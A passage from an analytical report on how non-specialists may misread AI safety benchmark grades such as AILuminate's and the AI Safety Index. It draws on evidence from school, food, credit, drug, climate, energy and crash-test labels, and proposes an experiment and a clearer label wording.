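People can mistake a safety label for a certificate only if they pay attention to it, and research on other labels suggests that they quite often ignore them. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), which deals with automated investment advice, reviews mixed results. A 2016 study found that seals on shopping websites increased trust and eased people's concerns. A 2008 study found no effect on trust, possibly because participants didn't understand the label or weren't familiar with it. The review also describes the idea that labels help only up to a point, so a system that people already find trustworthy gains nothing more from one.

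Some people react to a seal with suspicion. *Why So Skeptical?* describes an online experiment with 757 participants on seals that websites display to reassure visitors. Sceptical participants were more likely to suspect an attempt to manipulate them, trusted the provider less, and felt less protected. One Swiss interviewee in the study by Scharowski and colleagues reacted similarly to the label's four headings: "Beautiful words, but all blah blah blah."

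It isn't clear why the Swiss survey found a rise in trust while Wischnewski and colleagues generally found none. The Swiss participants read an introduction to the label, rated its criteria and rated their trust twice, all of which drew attention to the label. Someone who glances at a badge on a website gives it much less thought, so the Swiss figures may describe careful buyers better than hurried ones.

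These results count against the claim that people generally take labels for guarantees, but they don't show that people understand labels. Someone who ignores every label hasn't understood that AILuminate's grades are relative, and will also ignore "Poor", the grade most worth noticing. Average trust may also look reasonable even if a third of readers trust a grade far too much and another third far too little.

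### Grades for schools, food and bonds

Non-specialists can misread a grade even after it has been in use for a long time. US officials report results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a test given to a sample of schoolchildren nationwide, as Basic, Proficient and Advanced. Proficient is a demanding standard, and the agency that publishes the results says it doesn't mean "at grade level". About a third of ten-year-olds reach it in reading. Yet politicians and journalists often cite these results to claim that two-thirds of American children can't read at grade level.

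"Proficient" is a clear example of a word that seems self-explanatory but is misread. It also shows that a publisher's explanation may not reach the people who repeat the result. Proficient is an absolute grade with a high threshold, so misreading it makes schools look worse than they are, whereas critics of AI grades worry about misreadings that make systems look safer than they are. The public claims also don't show what share of parents make the mistake.

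Food labels are closer to AILuminate because they are supposed to support comparisons. Nutri-Score, which several European countries use, grades packaged food from A to E to help shoppers choose between similar products, such as two breakfast cereals. Under its original rules, a diet cola could get a better letter than olive oil, so a shopper who took the letters as general advice on what to eat would be misled, although the letters could still help with choosing a cereal. Pfeuffer cites a 2022 experiment as evidence that Nutri-Score can also protect shoppers from the influence of sugar claims on packaging.

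AILuminate's readers face a similar problem when they compare grades across hazards, because the limit for "Very Good" is twice as high for child sexual exploitation as for hate.

Credit ratings suggest that experts can also mistake a grade for a certificate. Rating agencies used the same letters for company bonds and for securities built from mortgages. Companies with the top rating, AAA, have very rarely defaulted, but many AAA mortgage securities suffered heavy losses in the financial crisis that began in 2007. The buyers included banks and pension funds with professional analysts.

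Many financial rules gave investors an incentive to hold highly rated securities, so some may have bought them for the rating while doubting what it meant. Their purchases therefore don't prove that they misread the letter ratings. Similarly, a purchasing officer whose contract template demands a "Good" could follow it without believing that the chatbot is safe, and a survey of the officer's beliefs would not detect this reliance on the grade.

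### How publishers and the press describe the grades

Readers who look for an explanation of the grades may still take them for certificates, because one of MLCommons's two descriptions of "Good" calls it the "minimum acceptable" level of safety. This implies that "Fair" is unacceptable. Two Mistral models were graded "Fair" in the launch results, so MLCommons would have declared them unacceptable, although it had only compared them with the reference.

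One question in the same FAQ is whether a system can "pass the benchmark" by refusing to answer, but AILuminate has no pass mark. People naturally talk about passing a test, which is partly why the confusion is hard to avoid. A patient reader can work out the right interpretation from MLCommons' caveats, which are also in the FAQ, but has to choose it over a wrong one on the same page.

EuroSafeAI's page could encourage all three mistakes. It titles the results "Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity", then warns that the data are preliminary and that EuroSafeAI will revise the methods. Lower down, it calls the same results an "Alignment Index". The criteria are human rights, democracy, historical accuracy and the avoidance of socially harmful actions. None of these is specifically about self-harm or medical advice, which a parent would probably expect a safe AI certificate to cover.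 The introduction also mentions conformity with the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, so a hurried reader might think the EU had approved the models.

The grades have fixed cut-offs, so readers are right to take them as absolute. But setting a cut-off at 80 out of 100 doesn't show that a score of 80 is safe enough.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned that the scores in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 Index are "not certifications of how safely individual models perform in production". It explained that the grades are averages of expert assessments and also cover areas such as governance and transparency. It advised companies to ask suppliers for current test results and independent testing instead of relying on the grade. This is unusually clear for press coverage of the Index, but eWeek writes for technology buyers, who need the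 warning less than most people do.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* had no such warning. It explained that seven outside reviewers had graded the companies, largely from public documents, and that the Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks. The article was mainly about the companies' broken or weakened promises, so a reader would probably gather that the grades concern the companies' conduct. Someone looking for a verdict on ChatGPT could still take OpenAI's C for one.

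NDTV, an Indian news outlet, published an agency report that called the Index a "safety ranking". The report listed the six categories but didn't mention that the grades aren't certifications. It also said that all nine companies were failing to deal with existential threats. That description is defensible, because the experts had called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate", but three of the nine had received a D or D+ in that category rather than an F. One paragraph put DeepSeek just behind xAI, which matches its eighth-place score, but another listed it as fifth.

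None of the three outlets claimed that anyone had certified a product. Their coverage shows how a careful explanation of a grade can get shorter as the grade is repeated, but it doesn't show what readers believed afterwards.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A fairly simple experiment could measure all three mistakes. Researchers would tell each participant about only one chatbot, because a parent often looks up only one and a table of several would be a clue that the grades are comparisons. They would randomly assign participants to five groups. The example below uses a chatbot that gives violating responses to 5% of hate prompts, a rate AILuminate would grade "Very Good".

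| Group | What participants see |
|---|---|
| No result | A description of the chatbot and its price |
| Number | "5% of its responses to hateful prompts broke the rules" |
| Word | "Very Good" |
| Both | "Very Good: 5% of its responses to hateful prompts broke the rules" |
| Word and comparison | "Very Good: at most half as many rule-breaking responses as [the name of the reference system]" |

Participants would first make a decision, such as whether to let a twelve-year-old use the chatbot alone. Asking them beforehand what the grade means might make them think harder than they normally would. They would then answer questions about each possible mistake, each with a "don't know" option, since someone who admits to not knowing hasn't misread the grade.

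Researchers could test whether non-specialists take the grade as absolute by asking them whether every chatbot in the test, including this one, might be too unsafe for children. The correct answer is yes. Researchers could test their understanding of its scope by listing eight things, such as hateful content, long conversations and the accuracy of medical advice, and asking which ones the result covers. They could test for belief in official approval by asking whether a government agency has approved the chatbot and whether anyone has promised to pay for harm it causes.

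The number group is needed because percentages can mislead too. Some participants may take 5% to mean that the chatbot is 95% safe. The group without a result shows how many people assume official approval without seeing a score or grade. If 30% of that group assume it, compared with 32% of those who see "Very Good", the grade doesn't cause most of the mistake.

The necessary sample isn't large. To compare two groups in which shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ make a given mistake, researchers need about this many people in each:

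$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 40% of one group and 30% of another make the mistake, $n$ is about 353, so five groups need roughly 1,800 people. Some participants won't pay attention. In their first experiment, de Almeida and colleagues removed 38 people who had agreed that they had never used a smartphone, leaving 128. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 2,300 people. Scharowski and colleagues paid their survey participants 3 Swiss francs each, so paying 2,300 people the same amount would cost about 7,000 francs. Running the experiment separately for "Poor", "Good" and "Very Good" would triple the cost, and would show whether people misread praise more often than criticism.

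Each of the three views predicts a different result. If people who see only the word make no more mistakes than people who see the number, and make better decisions, MLCommons has good reason to keep its words. If they make many more mistakes, but adding the number or the comparison brings these back down, the problem is the wording, which MLCommons can fix. If most people in every group take any favourable result as proof that the chatbot is safe, better wording won't help much, and the case for a threshold that justifies their belief becomes much stronger.

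## Do warnings and redesigned labels prevent misreading?

Organisations in other fields have tried to stop people misreading a word or grade by adding a short explanation, putting a number beside the word, resetting a scale that had drifted, giving ratings an expiry date, or dropping the overall word.

### A short explanation

People read too much into even official decisions, such as US drug approval. In 2011 Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two doctors at Dartmouth, published a randomised trial with 2,944 US adults. According to Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*, 39% of participants believed that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and a quarter believed that it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

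The trial tested whether a brief explanation would improve people's choices. Participants chose between two cholesterol drugs, one shown to reduce heart attacks and one shown only to lower cholesterol. They also chose between two heartburn drugs, one newly approved and one approved eight years earlier. Some participants got no explanation. Others learned that lower cholesterol doesn't always mean fewer heart attacks, or read that "It takes time to establish the safety of new drugs". Another group got the same explanations plus advice on which kind of drug to ask for.

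With an explanation, the share choosing the drug that reduced heart attacks rose from 59% to 71%, and the share choosing the older heartburn drug rose from 34% to 53%. The advice made no difference to either result. If this carries over to AI, a neutral sentence such as "this grade is a comparison" might work as well as an instruction not to rely on the grade.

The explanation also made participants somewhat more willing to question a doctor's recommendation. *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (Medical Xpress, 2011) reports that researchers asked participants what they would do if their doctor recommended the drug that only lowered cholesterol. Of those who had read the explanation alone, 58% said they would ask for the other drug, compared with 49% of those who had read nothing.

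The choices in the trial were hypothetical, and some people may have chosen the better drug for the wrong reason. Only 41% of those who read the explanation alone both chose the older heartburn drug and said it was safer, up from 26%. The explanations described the evidence for each drug, not the meaning of approval, so the trial doesn't show that anyone stopped seeing approval as a guarantee. Participants read the explanation as part of the task, whereas a parent who sees an AILuminate grade in an advertisement would have to look up the caveats.

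### A number beside the word

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, gives its probability words fixed meanings. For example, "very likely" means more than 90% and "unlikely" means less than 33%. In a 2014 study, the psychologist David Budescu and three colleagues tested how the public reads these words in 24 countries and 17 languages.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a study that collected almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability that each was meant to convey. One group saw the original sentences and had the IPCC's table of definitions. The other group saw the range inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

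Overall, 27% of people understood the words as the IPCC intended in the first format, and 40% did when the numbers were in the sentence, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma's science news report on the study. Most people had taken "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Adding the numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme words.

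Since both groups had the definitions, the gain came from moving them next to the words. This matters for AILuminate because MLCommons shows the grades in one table and explains them further down the page.

Still, 60% misread the probability even when they could see the range. Budescu suspects that some participants let their own views about climate change affect their answers. A parent's trust in a brand could similarly affect how they read "Very Good: 5%".

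People who confidently misread a word have no reason to object to it, so MLCommons shouldn't take a lack of complaints as proof that readers understand its grades. One IPCC author relied on a lack of complaints, seeing no reason to change the IPCC's format because policymakers from 195 countries had raised no serious objection to it.

Another option is to change the definitions to fit the readers. Budescu and his colleagues asked people what the four words meant to them in daily life, and used the American answers to set new cut-offs. About 40% of the British and Australian answers matched the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

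MLCommons could similarly ask people what percentage of violating responses they would expect from a "Very Good" chatbot. If most people said less than 1%, a band that extends to 11.3% for child sexual exploitation would be hard to defend. Cut-offs based on such a survey would be absolute, but they would reflect what people think the word means rather than how much risk is acceptable.

### Showing both numbers

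A label with the claim that a chatbot gave "at most half as many" violating responses omits the number being halved. Schwartz and Woloshin (2013), in *The Drug Facts Box*, criticise an advertisement for the cholesterol drug Lipitor for the same omission. The advertisement claimed that the drug cut the risk of stroke "by nearly half". The risk over four years was 2.8% without the drug and 1.5% with it, a difference of 1.3 percentage points.

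Schwartz and Woloshin propose a one-page table that shows how often each benefit and side effect occurs with and without the drug. In a trial with 231 people, 68% of those who saw advertisements with such a table chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who saw standard advertisements. In an earlier study, 97% could read percentages from the table correctly. Percentages alone worked at least as well as percentages combined with frequencies such as "5 in 100", so a label wouldn't need both. Schwartz and Woloshin declare a financial interest as co-founders of the company Informulary.

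To compare these results, one can calculate what share of the poor answers each remedy removed. If $e_0$ is the share of poor answers without the remedy and $e_1$ is the share with it, the reduction is

$$\frac{e_0 - e_1}{e_0}$$

| Remedy | Poor answers without it | Poor answers with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation, cholesterol drugs | 41% | 29% | 29% |
| Explanation, heartburn drugs | 66% | 47% | 29% |
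| Number moved beside the word, climate reports | 73% | 60% | 18% |
| Box with both numbers, heartburn drugs | 69% | 32% | 54% |

The tasks were too different for this to be a ranking. A "poor answer" is a worse choice of drug in three rows and a misread probability in the other. If half of all readers took "Very Good" as an absolute grade, a label that reduced errors by this much would help many of them, but between 23% and 41% of all readers would still make the mistake.

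### Resetting a scale that has drifted

The EU has graded the energy efficiency of household appliances from A to G since 1995. As appliances improved, it added A+, A++ and A+++ above A instead of tightening the existing classes. It also raised the minimum standard, and after 2014 shops could no longer sell new fridges below A+. An A+ fridge therefore sounded excellent but belonged to the worst class still on sale, as Faure, Guetlein and Schleich (2021) explain in *Effects of rescaling the EU energy label on household preferences*.

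Before the EU's extended energy label took effect, the EU had evidence that it would influence buyers less than the old one. Heinzle and Wüstenhagen (2012), in *Dynamic Adjustment of Eco‐labeling Schemes and Consumer Choice*, analysed 2,244 choices between televisions by German consumers, some of whom saw the old A to G label and others the extended one. ZEW's *New European Union Energy Label Slows Down Sales of Energy-Saving Appliances* reports that people would pay 133 euros more for an A than for a B, but only 49 euros more for an A+++ than for an A++. The label's influence on the decision was over ten percentage points greater with the old scale.

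An earlier experiment by the same researchers tested a different proposal, with classes such as "A-20%" and "A-40%". According to Innovations Report's *New EU energy label critical for emissions' targets*, people thought the gap between these two classes was much smaller than the gap between A and B, though the difference in energy use was similar. Apparently, both classes looked like versions of a good grade. Readers may similarly underestimate the gap between MLCommons' "Good" and "Very Good", although these experiments did not test those words.

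Faure and colleagues point out that the experiment with A+++ had groups of only 90 and 97 people, and that the extended scale was unfamiliar at the time. But the EU eventually reached the same conclusion. Under Regulation 2017/1369, it returned fridges, washing machines, dishwashers and televisions to an A to G scale in March 2021. It deliberately left class A empty at first, so even the best fridges got a B. The regulation provides for another reset once 30% of the products sold reach class A, or half reach A or B.

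Before the change, Faure and colleagues tested the new label on 1,099 German households, who chose between fridges that differed in price, size, warranty, customer rating and energy class. People valued the most efficient fridges more when they saw only the new label than when they saw only the old one. This difference disappeared when they saw both labels together.

The new letters may not explain the whole effect. The researchers relabelled A+++, A++ and A+ fridges as B, E and G, so fridges that had been one class apart were now two or three apart. People might have responded to the wider gaps rather than to the simpler scale.

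Sales data also suggest an improvement. Doganoglu, Grzybowski and Verboven (2025) studied fridge sales in four countries and found that, controlling for product characteristics, average energy use fell after the reform, by 3.3% in France and 4.2% in Belgium. But these are before-and-after comparisons, and energy prices rose sharply in the same period, which would also have made efficient fridges more attractive.

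None of these studies asked people what the letters meant. They show that a reset can make a label more influential, which is good if the label deserves its influence. AILuminate's problem also differs from the EU's, because the EU kept its thresholds fixed while products improved, whereas MLCommons intends its reference to move with the market. The EU's solution combines the two approaches by keeping thresholds fixed until an announced date and then changing them for everyone. If MLCommons did the same, the result with two labels suggests that it should withdraw the old grades quickly instead of showing them beside the new ones.

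### Expiry dates

Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars and awards them up to five stars, makes its tests harder every few years, so a car that earned five stars in 2015 passed easier tests than one that earns five stars today. Euro NCAP publishes the year of the test with each rating and generally treats a rating as expired after six years.

Two cars show why the date of a rating matters. The Fiat Punto earned five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, when Euro NCAP retested the ageing model under much stricter rules. The Renault Zoe went from five stars in 2013 to none in 2021. The rules had again become stricter, but Renault had also replaced a side airbag that protected the head and chest with one that protected only the chest. A buyer who saw only the stars couldn't tell how much of the Zoe's drop was due to the airbag change and how much to the stricter rules.

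An expiry date stops a seller from using an old grade indefinitely, but it doesn't make a relative grade absolute or widen the scope of the test. Euro NCAP's rules alone don't show that car buyers notice the date. Its six-year limit would also be far too long for chatbots, because developers replace their models within months.

MLCommons requires companies to give the date on which they retrieved a grade, but this could mislead readers. A company could look up a 2024 grade in October 2026 and correctly print "retrieved in October 2026", and many readers would assume that the test was recent. The test date and an expiry date would be more useful.

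### Dropping the overall word

England's school inspectorate, Ofsted, used to give each state school an overall grade of Outstanding, Good, Requires Improvement or Inadequate. In November 2022 it inspected Caversham Primary School in Reading, which had previously been Outstanding. Inspectors graded it Good for education, behaviour, personal development and early years, but Inadequate for leadership because of failings in safeguarding. That made the overall grade Inadequate. The head teacher, Ruth Perry, took her own life in January 2023, and a coroner found that the inspection had contributed to her death.

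The government ended Ofsted's one-word overall judgements for state schools in September 2024, arguing that they gave parents little information while putting a great deal at stake for schools. In November 2025 Ofsted introduced report cards, which grade each area separately on a five-point scale from "urgent improvement" to "exceptional". Safeguarding is judged separately as "met" or "not met".

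Caversham's worst area determined its overall grade, much as a system's worst area did in v0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark. The rule made a serious failing obvious but hid what the school did well. AILuminate v1.0 has the opposite weakness, because a chatbot can be Poor on suicide and self-harm and still be Very Good overall. A report card, which grades each area separately, avoids both problems. AILuminate's detailed reports already resemble one, but readers see the overall word first and have to click to reach the hazard grades.

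In a YouGov survey for Ofsted, most parents preferred the report cards to the old reports, but this doesn't show that parents read the cards correctly. A parent might like the layout and still take "expected standard" to mean average, when it means that the school meets a standard. To test whether parents understand the cards, researchers would have to show them one and ask what they conclude about the school.

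Dropping the overall word grade may also make the results harder to use. Families made little use of Medicare's detailed nursing home measures before it introduced star ratings, and a parent faced with twelve hazard grades may likewise give up and choose by price. MLCommons could keep the overall grade easy to use without hiding the worst result by capping it, so that no chatbot with a Poor on any hazard could get better than Fair.

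### What MLCommons does now

MLCommons relies mainly on explanation to prevent misreading. Its English results page lists five limitations below the grades, including one headed "Relative safety", and then gives the rule for each grade. Readers who get that far have most of the information they need, but they may still misread the grades. Most people in Budescu's comparison group misread the words even though they had the definitions.

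The same page could mislead careful readers by saying that grades above and below Good indicate "significantly" higher and lower levels of safety, although two systems on either side of a cut-off may be almost identical.

On the French results page, MLCommons has a different list of limitations, without the item on relative safety. Readers don't learn until further down the page that the grades are relative. The introduction describes the French test as one "in the English language", and the limitations refer to v0.5. These are probably leftovers from older pages, but they show that written caveats are an unreliable safeguard, since MLCommons has to keep them correct in every language and version.

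The French page helps prevent one kind of misreading. It names three systems, including a version of xAI's Grok 3, that are missing because their providers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave out the results. A reader who looks for one of these systems therefore won't assume that MLCommons overlooked it.

People who see a grade in an advertisement may never visit either page, so the rules for advertisers matter more. As of November 2025, MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allowed a company to link to its official results or state its overall grade. A company that stated the grade also had to give the system, the language, the full benchmark name and the version. A footnote had to give the retrieval date and say who owned the AILuminate trademark.

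Some of these rules prevent misreading. Companies may not publish results from practice tests, compare grades across languages or versions, or imply that MLCommons endorses their product. All their statements must be "clear and correct", which would presumably bar them from advertising a Very Good grade as proof of safety.

But no rule requires a company to mention that the grade is relative. In the sample sentence, an invented chatbot called SmartAI Chat Model 3.2 "achieved a top-level grade of 'Very Good'" on the official English benchmark. The sentence is accurate but doesn't prevent any of the three ways of misreading a grade. It includes no comparison and no list of hazards. The word "Official" only distinguishes MLCommons' own test from the practice versions, but a parent could easily think it means a government was involved.

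### The sample sentence, rewritten

A better version would name the comparison, the rate, the uncertainty and the scope. The figures here are made up:

> SmartAI Chat Model 3.2 is rated Very Good compared with a small, freely available AI model. About 3% of its responses broke the test's safety rules (likely range 2% to 4%), versus about 10% for the comparison model. MLCommons, an industry and research group, ran the test in December 2024, using single questions in English about 12 kinds of harm. It did not test long conversations, attacks by experts or the accuracy of advice. The grade is not a safety certificate.

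The range would have to account for errors by the evaluator as well as chance in the choice of prompts. With 12,000 prompts, a range based on chance alone would be only about 2.7% to 3.3%, which would make the result look more precise than it is.

The evidence for these changes varies, and all of it comes from outside AI.

| Change | Misreading it should reduce | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system's rate beside the word | Taking a relative grade as absolute | Supported by the experiments on climate reports and hospital labels |
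| The comparison model's rate | Taking a relative grade as absolute | Indirect support from the Drug Facts Box |
| "Compared with" next to the grade | Taking a relative grade as absolute | Untested |
| The likely range | Treating a small difference as real | Untested |
| What the test covered and left out | Taking a narrow test as a verdict on the whole product | Indirect support from the short explanations about drugs |
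| "Not a safety certificate" | Assuming official approval | Untested |
| The date of the test | Treating an old grade as current | Used by Euro NCAP, but its effect on readers is untested here |

Showing the rate beside the word grade has the best support, and it is also one of the easiest changes to make because MLCommons already calculates the rate to assign a grade. The label should also show the comparison model's rate, since a percentage is hard to judge on its own.

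The line about certificates might correct a parent who assumes official approval, but it might also suggest a certificate to someone who hadn't thought of one. Some readers could take it for routine legal text and skip it. Schwartz and Woloshin's explanations worked by giving people a specific fact about the drugs, which "not a certificate" doesn't do. "No government agency has approved this chatbot" is more specific and might work better, if it is true of the product.

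The rewritten label is also too long for a small advertisement, though its roughly 80 words would fit on a web page. A company short of space could print only the first paragraph and link to the rest. MLCommons would first have to change its guidelines, which permit companies to state the overall grade but don't mention the rate.

Companies might also resist the longer label, because "Very Good" is a better slogan than "3% of responses broke the safety rules". A company that dislikes the label can stop advertising its grade, and MLCommons would then reach fewer of the parents it wrote the grades for. It could find out whether the longer label is worth that loss by showing it to one group of parents and the current sample sentence to another.
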